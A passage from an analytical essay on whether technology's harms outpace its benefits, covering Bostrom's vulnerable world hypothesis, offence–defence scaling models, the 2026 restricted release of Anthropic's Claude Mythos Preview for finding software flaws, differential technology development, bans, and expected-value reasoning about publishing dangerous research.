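Adding up benefits and harms makes sense when good years can follow bad ones, but it works badly when a harm leaves no later years to count. Suppose a technology brings a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation. Civilisation would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving any one year, but only about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000.

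Suppose civilisation gains a benefit of B each year until ruin comes, and the yearly chance of ruin is r. It will last 1/r years on average, so its expected total benefit is B/r. With B = 1 and r = 0.001, the total is 1,000. If a new technology doubles the yearly benefit and triples the yearly risk, the expected total falls to 2/0.003, or about 667, even though the change looks favourable in any single year, when the benefit doubles and the chance of ruin rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

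These figures assume that the risk never changes. A risk that falls over time is much less alarming. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 82 per cent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

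Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

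Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real bombs need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, but in this history anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could not realistically ban metal, and scientists in other countries would eventually discover any secret it kept. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

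| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear forces that protect whichever side strikes first |
| 2b | Many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | A climate so sensitive that it warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
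| 0 | People go ahead in good faith and are wrong about the danger | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Only type 1 depends on unusual malice, and a few malicious people are enough. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion contains 800 such people, even though q is 99.99999 per cent. Types 2a and 2b are collective-action problems like overfishing. Type 0 falls under s, the harm that comes with good use.

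Bostrom also shows that ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the worst possible technology, not the typical one, so it doesn't imply that harm usually grows faster than benefit. Even if that technology offered as much potential benefit as harm, as the strict reading of the proportionality claim requires, people could not gain the benefit after the harm had happened. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

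Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes over time. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering now makes it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction with much less money.

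### Central control as a danger of its own

Bostrom sees little promise in giving up technological progress altogether. He thinks this is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself be a kind of catastrophe. He gives more attention to preventive policing and global governance. He says a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

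The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replies that a government capable of this would also be a catastrophic risk. It would have to stay in power for centuries to protect humanity, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any invention that might help its opponents. It would want nuclear weapons to deter rebellion and AI to analyse its recordings, so it would develop some of the technologies that people fear. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens, whereas the black ball is still hypothetical. Tabarrok also doubts that a world government would use its power well, since existing governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels to please the small groups that benefit, despite the damage.

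Surveillance could reduce the risk from technology and still raise the total risk. If it cut the yearly risk from technology from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, but added a 0.1 per cent risk of an irreversible tyranny, the total would rise to 0.12 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bostrom would not necessarily deny that surveillance could raise the total risk. He gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but says that his argument does not settle whether they are desirable overall.

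Tabarrok would rather speed up invention, because some technologies are antidotes to others. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, could protect people from an engineered virus. If inventions are balls in an urn that contains one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it, drawing them one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black one first, while drawing both together avoids the danger.

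This argument is less convincing than his warning about governments. Inventing an antidote is much quicker than delivering it. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so a vaccine invented on the same day as the virus would not cancel it out. Tabarrok accepts that relative costs matter, since defenders might need a vaccine that costs $1 a dose if infecting a person costs an attacker $5. His argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote, and nobody knows whether that is true.

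### When attack and defence both get stronger

How well antidotes work depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the cost of attacking relative to defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

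Their cyberattack model is the simpler one. Suppose that a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker's effort, A, is enough to find A of them, and the defender's effort, D, is enough to find and fix D of them. If the two search independently, the defender will have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws that the attacker finds. As long as neither A nor D is greater than N, the number the attacker can exploit is on average

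A × (N − D)/N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Both sides are ten times as capable in the last row as in the first, but the attacker has nothing left to exploit. In this case, harm rises and then disappears as power grows, rather than increasing in proportion to power or faster.

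The model assumes that discoveries are proportional to effort, that the two sides find flaws independently, and that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern still holds if effort brings diminishing returns or if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, an overlap that helps the defender. The assumption about new flaws matters more in practice. If programmers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them, the defender never reaches the last row. The pattern also depends on equal effort, since an attacker with an effort of 10 can exploit five flaws against a defender with an effort of 5.

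Invasions follow the same pattern. A small army can't cover a long border, so an attacker can concentrate its troops and break through at a weak point, but a large enough army can defend the whole line. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France's defence might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

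The pattern appears when full protection at any one point stops an attack there, defenders can eventually protect every point, and attackers can find gaps before they do. An attack must also fail if every point holds and do real damage if one gives way. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose defenders launch one interceptor for each attacking missile, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that isn't stopped hits. On average, ten attacking missiles then score two hits and a hundred score twenty, so damage rises in proportion to the number of missiles. A ship could not prevent these hits by launching far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

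Biology may also favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of programs that predict how proteins behave. Even a very good program may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Software has a finite number of flaws, which defenders can remove, but people can't rewrite their own bodies in the same way.

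A greater advantage for attackers doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace is then cheap to maintain. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires expensive armies and any wars are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. This last result offers little reassurance about a weapon such as a pandemic virus, which would not stop spreading when one side won.

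### Cheap weapons and expensive safety

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume the attacker already exists, but a cheap technology also gives more people the means to attack. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that terrorists and insurgents adopt technology that is cheap, simple, and easy to buy and hide, and rarely choose the most advanced.

One of Cronin's two main cases is dynamite, which anarchists and revolutionaries used in a wave of bombings that reached 52 countries between 1867 and 1934. According to her data, attacks became more common as the price of dynamite fell. Her other case is the Kalashnikov rifle. The Soviet Union at first kept it secret, then supplied it to allies and rebel groups around the world. It was durable and easy to use, and Cronin links its spread to a rise in the success of insurgencies after 1945.

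This evidence doesn't separate the effect of price from other changes at the time. Anarchist newspapers were encouraging bombings while dynamite got cheaper, and many insurgents after 1945 were fighting weakened colonial empires. But Cronin's general point is hard to dispute. A nuclear bomb is vastly more powerful than a rifle, yet since August 1945 rifles have killed huge numbers of people in war and nuclear bombs have killed none. Ranking the two by the power of a single weapon would give the wrong order for deaths in war over that period.

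Lower prices spread benefits as well as harms, and most people who bought dynamite presumably wanted to break rock. Suppose that one buyer in 10,000 is a would-be attacker and that a lower price increases the number of buyers from 1,000 to a million. The expected number of attackers rises from 0.1 to 100, but the number of honest users also rises a thousandfold, so the ratio of good to harm stays the same. But if a single attack would be ruinous, the extra honest users don't make up for the higher chance that at least one buyer is an attacker, which rises from about 10 per cent to near certainty. Access therefore matters most for the technologies that can do the most damage in one use.

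Nielsen uses fire, which is cheap and available to everyone, to show what it costs to live with such a technology. People make fire safer by changing the surroundings, with safer materials, building codes and alarms, rather than by trying to invent a match that will light a candle but not a curtain. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or nearly $1,000 for each American. The harm a match can do therefore depends mainly on the building around it, and a fair account of fire's benefits should subtract the cost of protecting the building.

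Nielsen warns that defence does not automatically keep up with new threats, because it often relies on laws and institutions that change slowly. People had time to adapt to fire because a city that burned could rebuild and write a better fire code, which its neighbours could copy, but nobody could learn this way from a disaster that left no survivors.

### Claude Mythos

Cybersecurity in 2026 is a test of what happens when attackers and defenders can use the same powerful tool. In April, the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google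 and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in credits so that they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this kind of head start helps defenders. If defenders reach an effort of 8 while attackers are still at 2, the attackers can exploit 2 × (10 − 8)/10 = 0.4 flaws. If both sides had moved together to 5, the attackers could have exploited 2.5.

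But the model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the bottleneck had become verifying and patching them. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the formula becomes A × (N − D/2)/N. Attackers can then exploit 3.75 flaws when each side's effort is 5 and 5 flaws when it is 10, so the later stage in which power favours defence never arrives.

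Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in how powerful they appear, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It combines about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploits, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

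The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but the partners were also spending far more on looking for them. A start-up called AISLE says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a very heavily checked piece of software. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools on it. Curl may belong in the bottom row of the table, where defenders have searched so thoroughly that a better tool finds little.

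No immediate disaster followed. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because few people could use it. The restriction could also only delay wider access to such capabilities, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued in June. Uren interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious users.

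*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to AI and considers the slowest organisations, which may be the most at risk. A small hospital that hasn't updated its computers gains nothing when Microsoft fixes a flaw, and the published fix may show attackers where to look. The same advance can therefore make large companies safer and small hospitals less safe. Andrew Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), doubts that asking which side the overall balance favours is very useful, because the aim should be to help defenders either way.

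### Whether the past is a guide

Many people think the historical record settles whether harm grows faster than benefit, because pessimists have repeatedly been wrong about new technology. Bostrom agrees that technology's overall effect so far has been overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and income and life expectancy have risen greatly in the last two centuries.

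We should expect a good record even if harm grows with the square of power. In the example at the start of this section, value rises until P = 450, so someone living at P = 400 would have seen only improvement. They might notice that the gains were shrinking, from 80 for the first hundred units of power to 20 for the fourth. There would be no such warning before a black ball. And a civilisation that had drawn one would not survive to record it, so every surviving civilisation has a record without ruin.

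Tabarrok, who is optimistic about technology, calculates how little a history without catastrophe guarantees about the future. He estimates that people have made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries. At the upper end, such a history is more likely than not only if each batch of 100,000 had at least a 99.993 per cent chance of being safe. If inventors were producing three billion new things a year by 2200, as he thinks possible, that would be 30,000 batches a year, and at 99.993 per cent each the chance of surviving a single year would be about 12 per cent. The past is therefore compatible with a very dangerous future, though the calculation is not a forecast, because inventions could be far safer than the minimum.

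Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to an earlier step in the argument. She thinks "technology" is too mixed a class to forecast from. It includes ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and the monitors that keep people with diabetes alive. These have little in common except that they tend to increase people's abilities, which is not enough to predict whether the next one will be good. She also points out that people who praise technology's record often leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, as if weapons were not technology. She thinks "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe AI as accurately as "technology" does, and each label would lead to a different forecast.

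Defenders of the broad class can reply that it contains far more examples, and that people can choose a narrow class to get the answer they want. "New technology is usually good" is a sensible rule for someone who knows nothing else about an invention, but we usually know more, such as whether it can copy itself, how much it costs and whether anyone can defend against it. Elmore is right that this information should count for more than the label "new technology".

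The most dangerous classes of technology have the fewest members, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented example of a technology that could devastate civilisation, and nobody has used one in war for 81 years. A run that long would have had a 92 per cent chance of happening if the yearly chance of a nuclear attack had been 0.1 per cent, and a 44 per cent chance if it had been 1 per cent. We can't tell from this record which yearly chance is right, although the difference between them is enormous over 1,000 years.

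## Whether the benefits can be had without the dangers

A funding agency can choose between two projects if one offers more benefit for the same danger, even if it can't work out the yearly chance of a catastrophe from history. Vaccines and biological weapons have very different ratios of benefit to harm, so the choice matters, at least between finished products. If every technology had the same ratio, as the strict reading of the proportionality claim requires, choosing between equally powerful projects would be pointless. Society could decide only how much power to develop and how hard to work at getting people to use it well.

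It matters less if people can't have one product without the other. *Separability* is the degree to which people can get a technology's benefits without its dangers. In an earlier example, a vaccine offered 100 units of potential benefit and 1 of potential harm, and a weapon offered 1 and 100. Suppose a society develops only the vaccine, but this work also gives somebody part of the weapon's potential.

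| Share of the weapon's potential that comes with the vaccine | Potential benefit | Potential harm | Tilt (b/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 100.01 | 2 | 50 |
| 10% | 100.1 | 11 | 9 |
| All | 101 | 101 | 1 |

A leak of only 1 per cent halves the tilt. A society that chooses its products carefully may therefore gain much less than it expects if the knowledge behind them spreads.

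### Von Neumann's case against separation

In his 1955 essay, von Neumann called suppressing the most dangerous-looking technologies a "pseudosolution". He thought the parts of technology and science were so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques, he argued, lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". For example, engineers had used nuclear reactors to make plutonium for most of the technology's first fifteen years, and he expected the same technology to supply cheap electricity.

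He also doubted that secrecy could keep techniques apart for long. He thought governments had managed to separate secret military science from open science for perhaps half a decade. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to disappear within about ten years. He gave no data for either figure, though he had worked on secret weapons research.

Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a country can gain an advantage by breaking a ban on a technique that has military uses and is close to permitted ones. Someone would have to enforce the ban worldwide, and von Neumann thought that an authority powerful enough to do this could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He also thought people would accept such restraint only if the disasters they feared had already happened. Abolishing war seemed a better solution to him, but he doubted that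 fear of destruction would be enough to achieve it, and he was left hoping for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

This is a strong argument against permanent separation, but temporary separation may still be valuable. Von Neumann admits that a few years' lead can matter in military secrecy, and it could matter just as much to people preparing a defence against a dangerous invention. His point about rivalry also depends on how useful the banned technique is, since a country gains nothing by secretly developing a weapon that doesn't work.

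### Whether people will eventually invent everything

Delay may be all that anyone can achieve if every important invention is bound to arrive eventually. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a version of this idea called the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Knowledge and instruments keep improving, so an invention that would take a huge effort today may take a tiny one later. If a government refuses to fund it, someone else may reach the same capability by an easier route.

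Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could have. He also points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg supports the conjecture with examples of ideas that were developed long after they were conceived. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with an airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. These cases show that a neglected idea can return, but they are a biased sample. People remember Leonardo's airscrew partly because helicopters exist, and nobody has a list of the ideas that were never revived.

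Sandberg's argument from the number of inventors is better. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging this and going ahead. With one laboratory, the chance that the project goes ahead is 5 per cent. With ten that decide independently, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and with fifty it is about 92 per cent, even though all of them may have good intentions. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because a single laboratory's mistake is enough for the project to go ahead.

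Nielsen replies that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people search, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A machine with 20 parts, each of 100 possible types, has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible designs. Someone who had tested a billion designs a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 20 trillion of them. Nielsen concludes that people's ideas and institutions make a real difference to which technologies they build.

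Sandberg accepts that people will never build most possible machines, but finds this uninteresting because the conjecture is about capabilities. Nobody will build most possible bridges either, yet engineers can cross most rivers. The disagreement therefore depends on what fraction of possible designs would provide a dangerous capability. If one design in a million does, someone who tries ten million at random has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of finding one. If only one in 10³⁰ does, they will almost certainly find none. Inventors don't search at random, so their chances are better, but nobody knows how rare the most dangerous designs are.

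### Getting the protection first

The order of inventions can matter even if the completion conjecture is true. Sandberg traces this idea to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also studied how to defend cities under siege and shared what they learned, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern approach is *differential technology development*, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that raise it. Bostrom (2019) argues that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the destructive ones they guard against or, failing that, soon after. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and the defence against it in 20, and the chance of disaster in between is 1 per cent a year. The total risk over that gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If funders bring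 the defence forward by four years and regulators delay the danger by three, people still invent both technologies, but the gap falls to three years and the risk to about 3 per cent.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defines the approach more narrowly, as changing the timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. By this definition, a better cancer drug doesn't count merely because it is beneficial. The paper presents the approach as one way to generate policies, which governments should then weigh against other concerns. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) renames the approach. Both papers distinguish three kinds of protective technology, and Sandberg gives examples of them.

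| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at power stations; electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the damage | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy; replacements for chemicals that destroy ozone |

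The categories overlap, since an airbag could equally count as a change to the car, but they are useful because they suggest different things to fund. Someone worried about coal, for example, could pay for cleaner chimneys, flood defences or solar panels.

Protective technology has to be used properly. The US military was slow to fit electronic locks to its nuclear weapons after being ordered to in the 1960s, and Sandberg cites a claim that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. He concludes that safety often fails when it is added late and should be built in from the start.

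Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas.

This is probably too optimistic. Sandberg notes that Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and that people may have practised it centuries earlier. So a partial defence existed within a few decades of Columbus, if not before, but not in the Americas. The invaders would also have had to share it with people they were trying to conquer. If they had kept it for themselves, it might have helped the conquest. A defence that arrives first is therefore useful only if it reaches the people in danger.

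Clean energy is better evidence because it is a real case. By Sandberg's account, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, after ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase), the price would be about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8¹⁰). Early buyers paid high prices and made panels cheaper for later buyers. According to *Differential technology development* (2022), the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which is encouraging given how long people have burned coal.

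Sandberg also mentions encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all of today's codes, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to introduce codes that it couldn't break. This is an unusually favourable case, because experts know what the threat is and have years of warning. But spies can record coded messages now and decode them once they have such a computer, so the new codes have to be in use well before then.

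The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when a project is beneficial. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of recognising the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A protective invention may need only one person's cooperation, whereas a ban needs almost everyone's. Scientists also tend to welcome new funding and resist limits on their work, so Sandberg thinks speeding up protective technologies may be politically easier than slowing dangerous ones.

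Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more emphasis on acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls his philosophy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He is enthusiastic about technology in general, but worries that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power. He therefore wants people to speed up the development of technologies that help them defend themselves.

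The words "decentralized and democratic" matter because protection can itself concentrate power. People can protect themselves with masks without anyone's permission, but a network of cameras protects them only if they can trust whoever watches the screens. Buterin's version presumably favours protections like masks, but it offers less help with threats that only a central authority could detect or stop, such as a small group secretly building a weapon.

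### Telling protection from danger

Differential technology development requires people to know which technologies are protective. Bostrom admits that the idea makes no sense with his original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures, which give a clue to their colour before anyone draws them.

Clues to a technology's dangers can be easy to miss. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives,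 because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raises the harder problem that informed people disagree about what counts as defence. A good shield against nuclear missiles would save cities, but a country that had one would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to attack first. Its enemy might also attack before the shield was ready. Even a vaccine could help an army that planned to spread a disease. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically change the climate, while others see geoengineering as protection against global warming.

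Opinions about what counts as differential technology development also change. Nielsen points out that in 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now say this qualifies, although he has come to think that superintelligence might be essential for defence.

Sandberg is more hopeful because he thinks people often disagree about whether a technology is good overall but agree more about what makes it safer. Nielsen accepts this for some existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. They disagree mostly about new technologies with indirect effects. A missile shield, for example, works partly by changing what two governments expect each other to do, whereas a fire-resistant wall slows a fire directly. Funders will therefore make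 fewer mistakes if they favour inventions that act directly on a known danger.

Bostrom concedes that even a well-chosen order of inventions won't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence after both technologies have matured. Nielsen adds that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who make it.

### Bans that worked and bans that failed

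The alternative is to stop people from developing or using a dangerous technology at all. Sandberg compares past attempts and finds that their results vary widely.

In 1995, governments agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, which came into force in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a militarily useful weapon before it was used in battle. Interest in blinding weapons seems to have remained low, although some countries have developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or disable sensors. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks these bans have worked simply because very few people want to clone themselves.

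The US government was much less successful when it tried to keep strong encryption from criminals and foreign enemies in the 1990s, because programmers could easily copy code and send it abroad. Bans on recreational drugs have also failed to prevent widespread use, but they sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs, because researchers need funding and usually obey the law, while dealers are already breaking it.

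None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he concludes that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many groups are involved.

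These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is weak. Sandberg chose the cases himself, and a ban on something nobody wants may get credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway. The 1977 treaty against hostile weather modification, for example, covers the kind of climatic warfare that von Neumann feared, and nobody has developed militarily useful weather control since. But early attempts at cloud seeding during the Vietnam War were unreliable, so governments may have given up little by signing.

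The ban on CFCs is more impressive because people wanted the refrigerators that used them. It succeeded partly because companies could make substitutes, which left fewer people with a reason to break the rules. Bans and protective technologies can therefore support each other.

A single supplier can also make control easier. Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that the company's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. If so, this separation would last much longer than von Neumann's half a decade, because a competitor needs specialised equipment and experience as well as information.

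Nielsen also defends imperfect bans by comparing them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. The comparison holds when the damage depends on how many people break the rule. If 1,000 factories each release one tonne of a pollutant and a ban closes 950 of them, the harm falls by 95 per cent. The comparison is weaker when one violation could be fatal. Suppose 1,000 groups have a technology that could destroy civilisation, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of using it, and a ban stops 950 of them. The chance that at least one of the remaining 50 uses it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

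Sandberg argues that a weapon anybody could make cheaply at home is harder to ban than one that needs a huge factory, and more likely to reach someone who would use it. He expects people to develop cheap, deadly technologies sooner or later despite attempts to ban them, which is his main reason for wanting defences in advance.

### Removing dangerous material from AI models

Some AI developers choose a model's training data to try to remove its dangers while keeping its benefits. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its biological model Evo 2 on genetic sequences from roughly 128,000 genomes. According to Nielsen, the institute left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The resulting model treated real human viruses as biologically implausible and did extremely poorly when researchers prompted it to generate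 them.

The Arc Institute removed much of one danger while keeping a model of the rest of biology, but it also lost some of the benefit. Gene therapy relies on modified viruses and needs much of the same knowledge that creates the danger, so a model with little information about human viruses is less useful for it.

Developers could try the same approach with hacking. In an invented example, a model scores 40 per cent on a hacking test, and its successor scores 80 per cent, or 70 per cent if the developer removes material about cyberattacks. The removal cuts the increase from 40 percentage points to 30, preventing only a quarter of it.

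Hacking might be harder to filter out than knowledge of viruses because it relies heavily on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming. A model that gets better at finding and fixing mistakes in code will probably also get better at exploiting them. By contrast, a model can study bacteria without the genetic sequences of human viruses. Developers may therefore find it easier to remove specific facts than a general skill. The limits that filtering creates may also be reversible.

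### Deciding whether to publish

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas examines a procedure for a scientist deciding what to do with a dangerous discovery she has already made. She lists the possible outcomes of each choice, estimates how likely and how good or bad each outcome is, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and adds up the results for each choice. She then makes the choice with the highest total.

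Douglas's example is a scientist deciding whether to begin a project on how a flu virus might become able to spread through the air. The arithmetic is the same if she has finished the project and is deciding whether to publish. Suppose publication has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. If she doesn't publish, neither will happen.

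| Outcome of publishing | Net lives saved | Probability | Value times probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and no attack | 5,000 | 47.5% | 2,375 |
| Attack and no vaccine | −100,000 | 2.5% | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 2.5% | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 47.5% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | −2,500 |

Publishing would lead to 2,500 more deaths on average, so she should keep the discovery secret, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

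In reality, someone else might make the same discovery. Suppose that if she stays silent, there is still a 20 per cent chance of the vaccine and a 4 per cent chance of the attack. Silence is worth 0.2 × 5,000 − 0.04 × 100,000 = −3,000, which is worse than the −2,500 for publishing, so she should publish. The completion conjecture therefore matters even to one scientist, because the more likely others are to make the discovery, the less she can achieve by hiding it.

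She may also have more than two choices. Douglas mentions publishing only parts of the research or restricting who can read it. If a partial version had a 40 per cent chance of producing the vaccine and only a 1 per cent chance of leading to the attack, publishing it would save, on balance, an expected 0.4 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 lives. This is better than publishing everything or nothing, but it is possible only if she can separate what vaccine developers need from what attackers need.

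Some people would reject the procedure even if they knew all the probabilities. Douglas considers a finding with a 50 per cent chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of a bad use worth −100. The expected value of publishing is zero, the same as doing nothing, so the procedure gives no reason to prefer either. But publishing carries a 25 per cent chance of harm with no benefit, and a cautious scientist might reasonably prefer to avoid that risk. Douglas suggests that the procedure could give extra weight to bad outcomes if there is a sound argument for caution.

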